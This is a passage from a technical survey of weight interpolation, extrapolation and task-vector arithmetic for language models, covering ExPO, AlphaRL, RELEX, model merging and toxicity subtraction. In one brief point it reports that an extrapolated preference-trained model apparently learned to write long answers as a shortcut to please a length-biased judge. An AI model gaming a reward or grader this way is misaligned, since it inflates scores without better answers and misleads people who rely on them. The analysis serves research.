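They suggest that points on the line resemble checkpoints from a training run that gradually turns the Instruct model into the Thinking model. This could explain why harder problems need a higher α, and why a merged model can do better than a Thinking model that was trained for too long. They acknowledge that the developers didn't train the models this way and that the idea lacks a mathematical foundation.

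### Does the merging method matter?

*Revisiting Model Interpolation for Efficient Reasoning* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a well-chosen point on the straight line between two models' weights outperforms more elaborate merging methods. Yang and colleagues found similar results. Averaged over their five test sets, interpolation at α = 0.7 reached 89.9%, compared with 88.6% for task arithmetic, which adds task vectors, and 80.9% for TIES, which trims the vectors and resolves conflicting signs before adding them.

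Lan and colleagues compared seven established methods and found that most gave similar trade-offs. Spherical interpolation of the full weights could hardly have differed from plain interpolation. If the two smaller models' weight vectors have equal length, a distance of 7.9% of that length corresponds to an angle of about 4.5°, and the spherical and plain midpoints differ by less than 0.1%.

When Lan and colleagues deleted a random half of the weight differences between the two models and doubled the rest, the resulting models lost nearly all their language ability. This operation leaves half the weights at α = 0 and moves the other half to α = 2, well beyond the second model. It also adds a random error as large as the distance between the models. But three improvised methods that kept every weight between its two original values, such as replacing only the weights that differed most, all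 produced working models.

### A different α for each question

Since easy questions gain little from a high α, Yang and colleagues choose α separately for each question. The version that needs no training asks both models for an immediate answer and measures their confidence, C_I for Instruct and C_T for Thinking, from the probabilities of the answer's tokens. It then computes

S = 1 − (C_I + C_T)/2 + |C_I − C_T|

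α = 1 / (1 + exp[−(S − 0.3)/0.3])

α is higher when confidence is low or the two confidence levels differ. For example, confidences of 0.90 and 0.95 give α = 0.36, while 0.50 and 0.80 give α = 0.76.

With the 4-billion-weight pair, this method averaged 90.7% accuracy over the five test sets and used 40% fewer tokens than the Thinking model. A second version, which learns from comparisons between values of α, reached 91.6% with 29% fewer tokens. A fixed α of 0.7 reached 89.9% with 27% fewer tokens, so compared with it, the first version mainly saves computation and the second mainly improves accuracy.

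Building a new model for each question took about 5.3 seconds, or less than a second when both models were already in memory. Serving many users at once is harder unless α is fixed, because questions with different values of α can't share one set of weights.

*ThinkSwitch* (2026) keeps both an Instruct and a Thinking model, and uses interpolation to transfer a skill between them rather than to set a trade-off. It trains the Instruct model on answers obtained with the Thinking model's help, then interpolates to transfer the new skill to the Thinking model. The method is meant for narrow tasks and only suits model families that offer both versions.

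### Correct programs and fast programs

An Instruct and a Thinking model differ in many ways, so interpolating between them may change more than the intended property. Lan and colleagues found worse creative writing scores at some values of α, mainly because the answers mixed the two models' formats. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) avoided much of this problem by training policies that differed only in how strictly a program tested their code.

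Six policies were trained from the same fine-tuned model to solve competitive programming problems, each with a reward based on a different set of tests. The loosest reward used only tests with inputs shorter than 100 characters, so a slow brute-force program could succeed. The strictest used all the tests, including large ones that require an efficient algorithm. The other four used input-length limits in between. All six policies were evaluated on the full test suite at the end.

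Stricter rewards changed how the policies failed but had little effect on how many hard problems they solved. Over three training runs of a 32-billion-weight model, the share of programs that exceeded the time or memory limit fell from 17.3% after training with a limit of 1,000 characters to 8.7% after training with all the tests. The share that gave wrong answers or crashed rose from 37.5% to 49.0%.

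Some programs that ran out of time may also have contained errors. When Zheng and colleagues gave them 100 times as long, between 16% and 40% passed every test. They used a language model to judge most of the others. In total, 5% to 32% of the original time and memory failures turned out to be incorrect programs. The trade-off remained after these were reclassified.

Interpolating between a loosely trained policy at α = 0 and a strictly trained one at α = 1 reproduced the trade-offs of policies trained separately on intermediate tests. Each run of the large model without tools took about 11,300 GPU-hours, so replacing the four intermediate runs would save about 45,000 GPU-hours. Step 4 of the procedure calls for this comparison with directly trained policies, although the policies here were trained on intermediate tests rather than on a weighted sum of two rewards.

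The pattern continued beyond both policies. When the model could run Python code, the share of problems it solved stayed nearly constant from α = −0.5 to 1.5. Above α = 1, fewer programs exceeded their limits and more gave wrong answers. Further out, the model ran out of tokens more often before producing a usable program. The stable range was narrower for a model with 7 billion weights.

The model at α = 2 also wrote faster correct programs. On 141 problems that it and the strictly trained policy both solved, its programs ran 1.14 times as fast on average (95% interval 1.04 to 1.27). This comparison leaves out problems that only one of them solved, so it doesn't show whether the gain in speed outweighs any lost solutions.

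The problems a policy solves can also change with α while the total stays nearly constant. The policies solved 24% of the hard problems at every α, 29% at none and 47% at only some. With 10 attempts per problem, chance accounts for part of this variation, since a policy that solves a problem on 10% of attempts has a 35% chance of failing all 10. But the overlap between the sets of solved problems fell steadily as the values of α moved apart, from over 80% for neighbouring values to about 55% for the two extremes, which chance alone wouldn't explain.

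This variety makes a pool of models useful. Five models from along the extended line, sharing 250 attempts, solved 3.3% more hard problems than the best single model did with 250. Zheng and colleagues chose and tested this pool on the same problems, so the gain is probably overstated. On newer problems, the chosen pools helped only when there were many attempts and many submissions.

The change in behaviour came mainly from the middle of the network, although training had changed nearly all layers by similar amounts. Swapping the middle 32 of the 64 layers between the two policies reproduced the whole shift, while swapping only the first or last quarter had little effect. This gives some support to using separate coefficients for different parts of a network.

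Interpolation can work along a line where extrapolation does not. Zheng and colleagues also interpolated between a policy that did best with one attempt per problem and another trained to succeed at least once in eight attempts. Points between them formed a smooth trade-off, but extrapolating to α = −0.5 and α = 1.5 gave worse results with both one attempt and 100. The policies differed in training stage as well as objective, so the direction between them did not isolate the effect of the objective.

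### Training further after a merge

Iyer and colleagues (2024) object that gains from interpolation vanish with further training. This matters if the merge happens partway through training, but not if the merged model is used without further training.

Noise in SGD is one way this could happen. Suppose two copies of a network fluctuate independently around the same minimum of a quadratic loss. Averaging their weights halves the expected excess loss, because it halves the variance of the error. If training then continues at the same learning rate, the noise returns. If each step shrinks the current error by 10% before adding new noise, the excess loss is back to 94% of its original level after 10 steps. Lowering the learning rate after the merge would preserve more of the gain.

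Further training on only one of two rewards can also undo a compromise between them, because it pulls the policy back towards that reward's optimum. For the compromise to last, training has to continue on the mixture of both rewards.

In WARP, each round starts from an interpolated policy and the trade-off improves from round to round, which is evidence that repeated merging can be useful. But each round also adds new training and ends with another merge, so we can't tell from this improvement whether the gain from the earlier merge lasted.

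To test whether the merged model keeps its lead, one can continue training it and each original model with the same data, learning rate and number of steps. If the lead disappears, it is better to merge only at the end of training. The comparison should also count the compute used to train the second policy, because that compute could have been used to train a single policy for longer.

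## Extending a training run by extrapolating its weights

Extrapolation extends the line between two checkpoints of a training run past the newer one, in the hope of reaching the model that further training would have produced. Extrapolated models often score about as well as models trained for much longer. But a good score doesn't show that training would have reached the same weights, and for one of the most successful methods, the extrapolated weights are far from the trained ones.

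### Amplifying preference training

Preference training usually follows supervised fine-tuning and teaches a model which of two answers people prefer. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, looked for a way to get more of its effect without more training. Their method, ExPO, continues the line from the fine-tuned weights θ_SFT past the preference-trained weights θ_pref:

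θ(α) = θ_SFT + α(θ_pref − θ_SFT), with α > 1

They built models at α values from 1.1 to 1.5 in steps of 0.1, used a separate reward model to score each model's answers to a set of development questions, and kept the best α. For a model with 7 billion weights, this search fits on one 24-gigabyte GPU.

A short step past θ_pref helps if the reward still slopes upwards there. Preference training often stops on such a slope because a KL penalty holds the model close to its start. Suppose that training has found the best policy for a reward R and a penalty of strength β, and that the logits change linearly along the line. By the formula for penalised policies in the previous section, the policy at α is then proportional to

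π₀ exp(αR/β)

where π₀ is the fine-tuned model. This is the best policy for a penalty of β/α, so moving to α = 1.5 has the same effect as cutting the penalty by a third.

Zheng and colleagues tested ExPO on 12 open models with 1.8 to 70 billion weights. ExPO improved all 12 on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a GPT-4 model compares each answer with one from a GPT-4 baseline. The largest gain in win rate was 10.1 percentage points, but that model gained only 2.4 points on a version of the score that corrects for the judge's preference for long answers. The largest gain on the corrected score was 4.5 points.

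Extrapolation amplifies everything that training changed, including side effects. When Zheng and colleagues trained a model on 20% of the preference data, ExPO raised its corrected win rate from 12.9% to 21.3%, compared with 17.3% for a model trained on all the data without ExPO. After training on 40% of the data, ExPO added only 2.0 points, and even a small extension made the answers much longer. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the model had by then learned to write long answers as a shortcut.

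The method also needs a preference-trained model whose training started from the fine-tuned one. Extrapolating between fine-tuned versions of two different base models easily ruined the resulting model. Extrapolating between separately trained versions of the same model brought no improvement, and extrapolating from a pretrained model through its fine-tuned version lowered the reward.

### AlphaRL: from accuracy to weights

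ExPO doesn't try to predict any particular later checkpoint. For RLVR, several methods do. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* introduced one of them, AlphaRL, which rests on a finding about the change ΔW in each weight matrix. Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits such a matrix into a sum of simple parts, each a column vector times a row vector:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

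Taking only the largest part of each matrix, the rank-1 part, rescaling it to the length of the full change, and adding it to the original model recovered about 99% of the trained model's performance on average. Models trained by supervised fine-tuning needed many more parts.

AlphaRL uses this in five steps:

1. Train for the early part of the run, save checkpoints and measure their accuracy on MATH-500.
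2. Compute the rank-1 part of the change in each weight matrix at each checkpoint.
3. Fit a linear relation between the scaled column vectors and the checkpoints' accuracies.
4. Invert the relation to find the column vector for a target accuracy.
5. Multiply this vector by the row vector v₁ᵀ and add the result to the original matrix.

The fit therefore relates weights to accuracy and depends on training time only indirectly. The target is a relative accuracy of 1. Elsewhere the paper defines relative accuracy as a model's accuracy divided by that of the fully trained model. If that definition applies here, the method requires knowing or guessing the final accuracy in advance.

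The main tests used Qwen3-8B-Base and three training algorithms. The table shows average accuracy in percent on six benchmarks.

| Algorithm | After 40% of training | With AlphaRL | After full training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 46.3 | 53.3 | 53.4 |
| GRPO | 45.3 | 49.4 | 51.5 |
| RLOO | 46.4 | 48.5 | 50.8 |

The reported speedup of 2.5 times comes from training for only 40% of the steps. AlphaRL reportedly retains more than 96% of full performance, but the model already had most of that performance at the 40% mark. AlphaRL supplied nearly all of the remaining improvement for DAPO, two thirds for GRPO and about half for RLOO. The MATH-500 results are also not an independent test, because the fit used accuracy on the same questions.

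*On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* reports an average R² of 0.914 for the relation between column vectors and accuracy. With thousands of entries per vector and few checkpoints, this kind of regression can fit even random vectors closely, so the high R² is weaker evidence than it seems. The reported average error of under 5% in predicting later vectors is better evidence, as is the finding that matrices with a higher R² contributed more to performance.

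### Extrapolating from two checkpoints

Wang and colleagues use a simpler method. Given the weights at training steps t₀ and t₁, the forecast for a later step t is the point on the line at

α = (t − t₀) / (t₁ − t₀)

For checkpoints at steps 0 and 300 and a target of step 900, α = (900 − 0)/(300 − 0) = 3. If a weight rose from 0.0200 to 0.0203 in the first 300 steps, its forecast value at step 900 is 0.0200 + 3 × 0.0003 = 0.0209.

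The extrapolation also triples any random deviation in the checkpoint at step 300. Wang and colleagues recommend placing the starting point t₀ at 20% to 30% of the available training steps, to avoid the unstable early phase. With t₀ = 75, α rises to 3.67. If the deviations at the two checkpoints are independent and equally large, the forecast's error is √(3.67² + 2.67²) ≈ 4.5 times as large as either. A later starting point can therefore make the slope more representative but noisier.

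Wang and colleagues found that accuracy on AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems, rose with the target step and then fell. When they extrapolated from checkpoints at steps 0 and 300, accuracy peaked near step 900. They attribute the decline to errors in the estimated slope, which grow with α. They recommend choosing α on validation questions because the best value depends on the task.

### Returning to training between jumps

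To keep these errors from growing, Wang and colleagues alternate extrapolation with ordinary training, which they call periodic re-grounding. They train for m steps, compute the average weight change per step, add n times that change to the weights, and then resume training from there.

With m = 20 and n = 100, each jump is five times as long as the training move before it. Nine cycles use 180 steps of reinforcement learning and cover a nominal 1,080 steps. This schedule exceeded 0.38 accuracy on AIME24 after those 180 training steps, while standard training needed 1,100, a reported speedup of 6.1 times. A schedule that alternated 100 training steps with 100 extrapolated ones needed 900 training steps to reach 0.40, a speedup of 1.6 times.

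Such ratios are sensitive to small errors in accuracy because the standard run improved slowly. It gained 3.4 points between steps 800 and 1,200, or about one point per 120 steps. The accuracies average 64 answers to each of the 30 problems, so sampling alone can give them a standard error of up to 1.1 points, equivalent to about 130 steps at that rate. Still, noise can't explain the whole advantage, because the standard run had reached an accuracy of only 0.317 after 200 steps.

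After 200 training steps, the average score over four benchmarks was 43.8% with re-grounding and 42.1% without it. After 1,200 steps, the averages were 46.8% and 45.9%. Re-grounding improved the scores on all three mathematics benchmarks in both cases but slightly lowered the score on programming.

A higher learning rate would also lengthen each step, but it would amplify the noise too. When Wang and colleagues raised the learning rate tenfold, accuracy on AIME24 fell from 0.42 to 0.32. They report that a single step's gradient has a correlation below 0.03 with the dominant direction of the run. Averaging over m steps before jumping removes some of this noise. But if the noise is independent from step to step, a correlation of 0.03 grows to only about 0.13 over 20 steps, so even a successful jump may consist mostly of noise.

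### Extrapolating outputs instead of weights

Wang and colleagues also extrapolated the logits (next-token scores). At every token, they run both checkpoints and compute

l = l₀ + α(l₁ − l₀)

Suppose the only two candidate tokens have equal logits at the older checkpoint, and the newer checkpoint puts the first one 0.5 ahead. At α = 3 the lead is 1.5. The first token's probability is therefore 50% at the older checkpoint, 62% at the newer one and 82% after extrapolation. The method needs no new training, but generating text requires running two models, and the method doesn't produce a single new network that can be trained further.

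Output-space extrapolation averaged 46.7% across four benchmarks, compared with 44.8% for standard training. Wang and colleagues suggest that it continues the early improvement while avoiding damage late in training, when a model can become too certain of its answers (entropy collapse). In their runs, the weights stopped changing linearly around the time of such a collapse. They don't know which happened first, but if linearity breaks down before the collapse, it could serve as a warning.

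### RELEX: one direction per weight tensor

Wei and colleagues use all the early checkpoints instead of two. Their method, RELEX, treats each weight tensor (a matrix or other block of weights) separately:

1. Save a checkpoint at every step up to step T and subtract the original weights from each.
2. Write the change in the tensor at each step as one long row, and stack the rows into a matrix.
3. Use SVD to find the single direction v₁ that accounts for the most variation in these rows.
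4. Measure how far each change extends in that direction. This gives one coefficient per step, c(t).
5. Fit a straight line c(t) = at + b by least squares and extend it to the target step.
6. Multiply the predicted coefficient by v₁ and add the result to the original weights.

AlphaRL computes a new direction at each checkpoint, whereas RELEX finds one direction for the whole window.

Suppose a tensor has two weights, whose changes from step 0 are (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3.6, 5.7) at steps 25, 50 and 75, in some small unit. The underlying trend is (1, 2) per 25 steps, and the last checkpoint contains noise. The dominant direction of the changes is about (0.50, 0.86), and their coefficients along it are 2.23, 4.46 and 6.74. A line fitted to these coefficients reaches 45.0 at step 500, which gives a forecast change of (22.7, 38.9). Extrapolating from steps 0 and 75 alone gives (24, 38), which is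 further from the trend's value of (20, 40).

Wei and colleagues trained three models on MATH for 500 steps and compared the extrapolation methods. Each method used the first 15% of the steps for the two smaller models and 20% for the largest. The table gives accuracy on the MATH test set in percent.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48.2 | 64.0 | 73.9 |
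| Full RLVR | 71.5 | 85.5 | 88.5 |
| RELEX | 71.6 | 85.6 | 87.4 |
| Two checkpoints, weights | 70.4 | 82.8 | 87.2 |
| ExPO | 67.7 | 82.7 | 85.5 |
| AlphaRL | 67.3 | 80.7 | 85.0 |
| Two checkpoints, outputs | 64.9 | 79.2 | 81.8 |

RELEX matches full training on the two smaller models and falls 1.1 points short on the largest. Output-space extrapolation, which beat standard training in Wang and colleagues' experiments, comes last here. AlphaRL also does worse than its paper suggests. Neither result is strictly a failure to replicate, because the models and training data differ and AlphaRL's best results used 40% of the steps.

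Using a single direction seems to help by removing noise. With the 1.5-billion-weight model, fitting a straight line to the coefficient along that direction gave 71.6% at step 500. Fitting the raw weights gave 70.7%, and keeping five or ten directions gave about the same. Fitting a cubic curve to the coefficient gave 0.1%, because cubic terms grow rapidly outside the fitted window. A small neural network reached 72.1%, but it had been slightly below the straight line at steps 200 and 400.

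### Why a noisy reward might produce a straight path

Wang and colleagues offer an explanation for the regularity these methods rely on. RLVR scores each answer as a whole, so a good step in a failed solution gets the same penalty as the mistake that ruined it. They argue that most of these errors in assigning credit cancel over many answers, leaving an average push towards patterns that occur often in successful answers, while the effect of rarer patterns is too weak to stand out from the noise.

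A steady direction can emerge over many training steps even when each step is mostly noise. If each step combines a constant drift with independent noise ten times as large, the accumulated drift grows in proportion to the number of steps, while the accumulated noise grows only with the square root of that number. The two are equal after 100 steps, and after 900 the drift is three times as large as the noise.

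They support the idea of a constant direction with a theorem about GRPO. Let p be the model's current success rate, δ the change in the weights since the start, and v the average gradient of the log-probability of a correct answer, measured at the start. The theorem states that the expected GRPO gradient g satisfies

‖g − √(p/(1−p)) v‖ ≤ [(K + 2κ)‖δ‖ + 2CL‖δ‖²] / √(p(1−p))

Here K measures how much the gradients vary among correct answers, L is the largest gradient for any answer, and the constant C bounds second-order effects. The main assumption is that the gradient for any answer changes by at most κ‖δ‖ as the weights move, with κ small. This is a form of the lazy regime, in which a linearised network is accurate.

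Near the start, the gradient points almost exactly along v. Its size depends on the success rate p through √(p/(1−p)), which is 0.5 at p = 0.2 and 2 at p = 0.8, so the speed can change fourfold while the direction stays fixed.

The theorem assumes that the model responds almost linearly, and it concerns the expected gradient, from which the noise has already been removed, so it doesn't show that noise causes linearity. Many other training objectives would also have a nearly constant gradient close to the start under a similar assumption. Wang and colleagues don't report values for the constants, so we can't tell how far from the start the bound is useful.

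Their experiments rule out some simpler causes of the linearity. The weights remained about as linear when they replaced the AdamW optimiser with plain SGD, started from a model without supervised fine-tuning, or raised the learning rate tenfold. The last run had a median R² of 0.835 even though its accuracy was much worse, so a straight path can lead to a poor model.

Adding noise to supervised fine-tuning by randomly reversing the sign of the loss on some tokens raised the median R² of the weights from 0.426 to 0.582. Reversing the sign for whole sequences instead gave 0.568. With still more noise, R² fell.

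This is some evidence for the paper's explanation, but reversing signs also weakens the learning signal. If 40% of the signs are reversed, the average gradient is a fifth of its original size. Slower learning alone could keep the model in an early, straighter part of its path. A noise-free run with a weaker signal would separate the two effects. Even with noise, R² was well below the RLVR medians of 0.73 to 0.87.

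Like the weights, the outputs changed roughly linearly during training. On fixed texts, the median R² of token log-probabilities against training steps was between 0.73 and 0.84. Words such as "wait" and "but" became steadily more likely. Wang and colleagues found that one layer's second-order term was very small. Most of the change in that layer's output came from changes in its input.

### What a random walk would look like

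A straight-line fit to a weight's path can also have a high R² when the weight has no steady direction. If a weight moves by an independent random amount with mean zero at every step, it follows a random walk without drift, and its past steps don't help predict its next ones. Yet straight lines fitted to long walks of this kind have a mean and median R² of about 0.43, and about a quarter of them have an R² above 0.7. Econometricians have long known about this problem.

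The supervised run that Wang and colleagues use for comparison has almost exactly these values, with a median R² of 0.426 and 26% of weights above 0.7, so its R² is no evidence of a trend. The run is also an imperfect control. According to the text, it used the same base model as the RLVR run, but the table of settings lists a different base model, different data and a learning rate 1,000 times as high.

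In the RLVR runs, by contrast, 70% to 82% of the weights had an R² above 0.7. Independent random walks would not produce this across a dozen settings, so these runs seem to contain a real drift. The drift need not be strong, because a median R² of 0.8 requires only that, by the end of the run, it has moved a weight roughly one and a half times as far as the noise typically has.

For RELEX, the comparison with a random walk is less favourable. In a random walk with very many weights, the changes at steps s and t have a dot product proportional to the number of steps they share, which is the smaller of s and t. If one applies SVD to such changes over a window of T steps, the coefficient of the dominant direction is

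c(t) ∝ sin(πt/2T)

This curve is the first quarter of a sine wave, which is close to a straight line. A linear fit against time has an R² of 0.96, and the dominant direction accounts for 81% of the variation, even though no weight has any drift.

If the weights followed a random walk, the cosine between the change RELEX forecasts and the true change by a later step t would be about 0.90√(T/t). The table compares this calculation with measurements by Wei and colleagues on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The forecasts use a window of 75 steps, and the share in the first row is for one representative tensor.

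| Measurement | Steady drift | Random walk | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominant direction's share of variation among the top five | 100% | 84% | 81% |
| R² of its coefficient against time | 1 | 0.96 | above 0.98 for most tensors |
| Cosine between forecast and true change, step 100 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Cosine between forecast and true change, step 500 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Forecast length divided by true length, step 100 | 1 | 1.17 | 1.26 |
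| Forecast length divided by true length, step 500 | 1 | 2.47 | 2.70 |

The measured forecasts behave much more like those for a random walk than those for a steady drift. The direction that Wei and colleagues found from all 500 steps also fits a random walk. It agreed best with the true change near step 400, and a random walk would also agree best at step 400 among steps 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500.

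The match shows that a dominant direction with a nearly linear coefficient is weak evidence of a predictable path, since a random walk would have one too. It doesn't prove that the weights moved at random, because the calculation assumes independent noise of constant size and the measurements are averages over tensors.

Extending the forecast from step 100 to step 500 raised accuracy from 67.8% to 71.6%, so the direction must contain something useful. The weights probably make a small, useful drift within a much larger random movement. This would also fit the runs Wang and colleagues studied, because drift is easier to see in longer runs.

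### Why equal scores don't show an accurate forecast

At step 500, the RELEX forecast and the fully trained model have almost the same accuracy but very different weights. The forecast change from the original model's weights is 2.70 times as long as the true change, and the cosine between the two is 0.35. The forecast's component along the true change is therefore 2.70 × 0.35 ≈ 0.95 times the true length, and its perpendicular component is about 2.5 times that length. This puts the forecast weights about two and a half times as far from the trained weights as the original weights are, so predicting no change at all would have given a better forecast of the weights.

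Many points in weight space can have the same accuracy, especially once a benchmark score has levelled off. Wei and colleagues trained each model until its accuracy stopped improving, so their target was on a plateau. Most of the improvement also came early. With a 75-step window, the forecast for step 100 already scored 67.8% on the smallest model, which is 84% of the way from the original model's accuracy to the fully trained model's. Extrapolation should therefore be judged by how much of the remaining 3.7 points it can supply.

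Accuracy also depends on the window. Wei and colleagues tried windows of 50, 75, 100 and 125 steps. For the two smaller models, the 75-step window used in the main comparison gave the highest accuracy at step 500. Averaged over all four windows, accuracy at that step was 70.9%, 84.6% and 86.7% for the three models, which is 0.6, 0.9 and 1.8 points below full training. If the test used all 5,000 problems in the MATH test set, the standard error of a score near 71% is about 0.6 points, so a difference of 0.1 points between RELEX and full training could easily be due to chance.

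Further out, the window matters much more. This table shows the accuracy in percent of forecasts for step 1,000.

| Model | 50-step window | 75 | 100 | 125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 66.3 | 68.4 | 71.2 | 71.6 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 78.3 | 73.6 | 61.3 | 50.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 22.7 | 50.4 | 82.4 | 85.6 |

For the 4-billion-weight model, accuracy falls from 78.3% to 50.9% as the window used to estimate the run's direction grows. If the direction were constant, a longer window should improve the estimate. Wei and colleagues conclude that the dominant direction is more stable in some models than in others, and suggest monitoring it during training to choose the window.

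The evidence is also narrow. The RELEX experiments cover one training run for each of three Qwen models, all trained with GRPO on mathematics. Without repeated runs from different seeds, we don't know how much the best window varies by chance. Wang and colleagues measured linearity in models with up to 32 billion weights, but didn't test rewards based on human judgement.

### Nonlinear forecasts

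*Low-rank Optimization Trajectories Modeling for LLM RLVR Acceleration* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) fitted straight lines to the rank-1 parts of the weight changes at the first 10 checkpoints of RLVR runs and tested how well they predicted the next 5. In four models of different sizes, the lines predicted more than half of the updates poorly, apparently with an R² below zero.

An R² below zero on new data means the forecast has a larger total squared error than a constant equal to the average of the later values. When the values change little over five checkpoints, even a small offset in the forecast can make R² negative. But this R² does test prediction, unlike one computed on the fitted checkpoints.

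Chen and colleagues propose a nonlinear method called NExt. They train the model with LoRA, which makes the rank-1 part of each weight change more dominant, and save checkpoints. For each checkpoint, they compute the weight change since the start of training and since the previous checkpoint. They then train a separate predictor on the rank-1 parts of these changes and use it to extend the run.

Chen and colleagues report that NExt reduces training compute by about 37.5%, a 1.6-times speedup, with equal or better performance. RELEX claims a larger saving. The two papers disagree about whether the dominant part evolves linearly, but they measure different things. NExt follows the rank-1 part of each checkpoint's change, whose direction can turn from one checkpoint to the next, while RELEX fixes one direction for the whole window. In the RELEX experiments, the neural network did slightly better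 at step 500, so nonlinear methods may still have an advantage, though a single model isn't enough to tell.

### Using and testing an extrapolated checkpoint

Someone who only wants a better model can use extrapolation as a low-compute search along a promising line, even if the forecast weights don't match those of a real run. The last trained checkpoint should be the baseline. It is safest to increase the target step gradually and stop when accuracy on validation questions falls. Resuming training after a moderate jump, as in re-grounding, limits the damage from a poor direction.

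Testing whether a method forecasts training requires continuing the original run and comparing its weights with the forecast. A useful measure is the distance from the forecast to the true later weights, divided by the distance from the last observed checkpoint to those same later weights. A value below 1 means the forecast is closer to them than the last checkpoint is. The forecast model and the trained model should also agree on individual questions more often than two runs with different seeds do, since runs with equal average scores can solve different problems.

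## Steering by adding or subtracting a behaviour direction

A task vector is a model's weights after a round of training minus its weights before. Adding the vector to another copy of the model can give that copy a skill, and subtracting it can weaken a behaviour. Neither operation requires further training, but both can also change behaviours they were not meant to change.

### From task vector to edited model

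Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, introduced the basic procedure:

1. Fine-tune a pretrained model on examples of the skill or behaviour, and subtract the pretrained weights from the result. This gives the task vector τ.
2. Choose control tasks that the edit should leave alone.
3. Build models with weights θ + ατ at several values of α. A positive α adds the behaviour and a negative α weakens it.
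4. Test each model on validation examples from the target and control tasks. Keep the α that changes the target most without costing the control tasks more than a set limit, such as 5% of their original accuracy.
5. Test the chosen model on new examples.

A negative α extrapolates the line from the fine-tuned model past the pretrained one, so weakening a behaviour this way requires first training a model that shows more of it.

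### Early results on toxicity and forgetting

Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic internet comments, then subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model's weights. They used an automatic classifier to check 1,000 texts from each model for toxicity. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

| Model | Toxic texts (%) | Perplexity |
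|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.8 | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on toxic comments | 57 | 16.6 |
| Toxic task vector subtracted | 0.8 | 16.9 |
| Random vector of the same length | 4.8 | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | 1.8 | 17.2 |
| Trained to raise the loss on toxic comments | 0.0 | above 10¹⁰ |

The drop from 48 toxic texts to 8 is far too large to be due to chance. The advantage over fine-tuning on non-toxic comments is only about two standard errors. Training the model to raise its loss on toxic comments removed the toxicity by making the model unusable.

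They also subtracted task vectors from CLIP, an image-and-text model, to reduce its accuracy on each of eight image tasks, such as recognising cars or traffic signs. In the largest version, average accuracy on the target task fell from 64.8% to 19.0%, while accuracy on ImageNet, the control task, fell from 75.5% to 72.9%. Using a random vector instead lowered ImageNet accuracy by the same amount but reduced target accuracy only to 60.9%.

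The side effect on ImageNet wasn't linear. Adding the vectors at α = 1 also lowered accuracy, to 72.6%. If the effect were linear, adding them would have raised accuracy, because subtracting them lowered it.

Task vectors can also give one model several skills. Adding the vectors of two image tasks kept 98.9% of the accuracy of two separate fine-tuned models on average, and adding all eight kept up to 91.2%. Vectors can even stand in for missing labels. To classify the sentiment of Yelp reviews without labelled Yelp examples, Ilharco and colleagues combined three vectors:

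τ(Yelp sentiment) ≈ τ(Amazon sentiment) + τ(Yelp text) − τ(Amazon text)

The last two vectors come from training on unlabelled reviews. For T5-base, a text model, this raised accuracy on Yelp from 92.3% to 93.0%. Training on labelled Yelp reviews gave 93.4%.

### When each vector affects only its own task

Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, call the ideal case weight disentanglement. Each task vector changes the model's outputs only on its own task's inputs. For two tasks with separate sets of inputs, the output f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂) must equal

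- f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁) on inputs of task 1
- f(x; θ₀ + α₂τ₂) on inputs of task 2
- f(x; θ₀) on all other inputs

Local linearity alone doesn't secure this. If the output responds linearly, the two vectors change it by

α₁τ₁·∇f(x) + α₂τ₂·∇f(x)

The effects add up, but on a task 1 input the second term is zero only if τ₂ is at right angles to the gradient for that input. *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under a linear response, two tasks are disentangled exactly when this condition holds.

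A model with two weights, f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, shows how steering one task can affect another. Its output is linear in the weights, and its gradient with respect to the weights is the input itself. Let task 1 have the single input (1, 0) and task 2 the single input (1, 1). Adding (1, 0) to the weights raises the output by 1 on both tasks. Adding (1, −1) instead raises the output by 1 on task 1 and leaves task 2 unchanged.

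The angle between two task vectors therefore doesn't determine whether they interfere. Suppose the vector for task 2 is (0, 1), which affects only task 2. The vector (1, 0) is at right angles to it but interferes with task 2, while (1, −1) and (0, 1) don't interfere with each other, although their cosine is −0.71. Ilharco and colleagues found that vectors for different tasks are usually almost at right angles, but that doesn't rule out interference.

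Nor does disentanglement require linearity. The output on task 1 may change with α₁ in any way, provided that τ₂ doesn't affect it.

Liu and colleagues show that when a network responds linearly to weight changes, two tasks don't interfere if they rely on separate internal features. Real tasks often share features, so Liu and colleagues add a penalty during fine-tuning that pushes the columns of each weight update towards right angles with one another. This penalty improved several task-arithmetic methods.

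### Fine-tuning inside the linearised model

Some researchers had suggested that task arithmetic works because fine-tuning stays in the linear regime. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested this by putting CLIP's ordinary task vectors into the linearised model, then fine-tuned the linearised model directly to get new vectors. The table gives average accuracy in percent on the same eight image tasks, after adding all eight vectors or after subtracting the vector for the task being tested.

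| Model and vectors | Added, small CLIP | Added, large CLIP | Subtracted, small CLIP | Subtracted, large CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, no vectors | 48.4 | 64.4 | 48.4 | 64.4 |
| Ordinary model, ordinary vectors | 71.4 | 85.1 | 24.0 | 18.0 |
| Linearised model, ordinary vectors | 57.1 | 75.2 | 14.8 | 12.1 |
| Linearised model, its own vectors | 76.5 | 88.5 | 10.9 | 7.9 |

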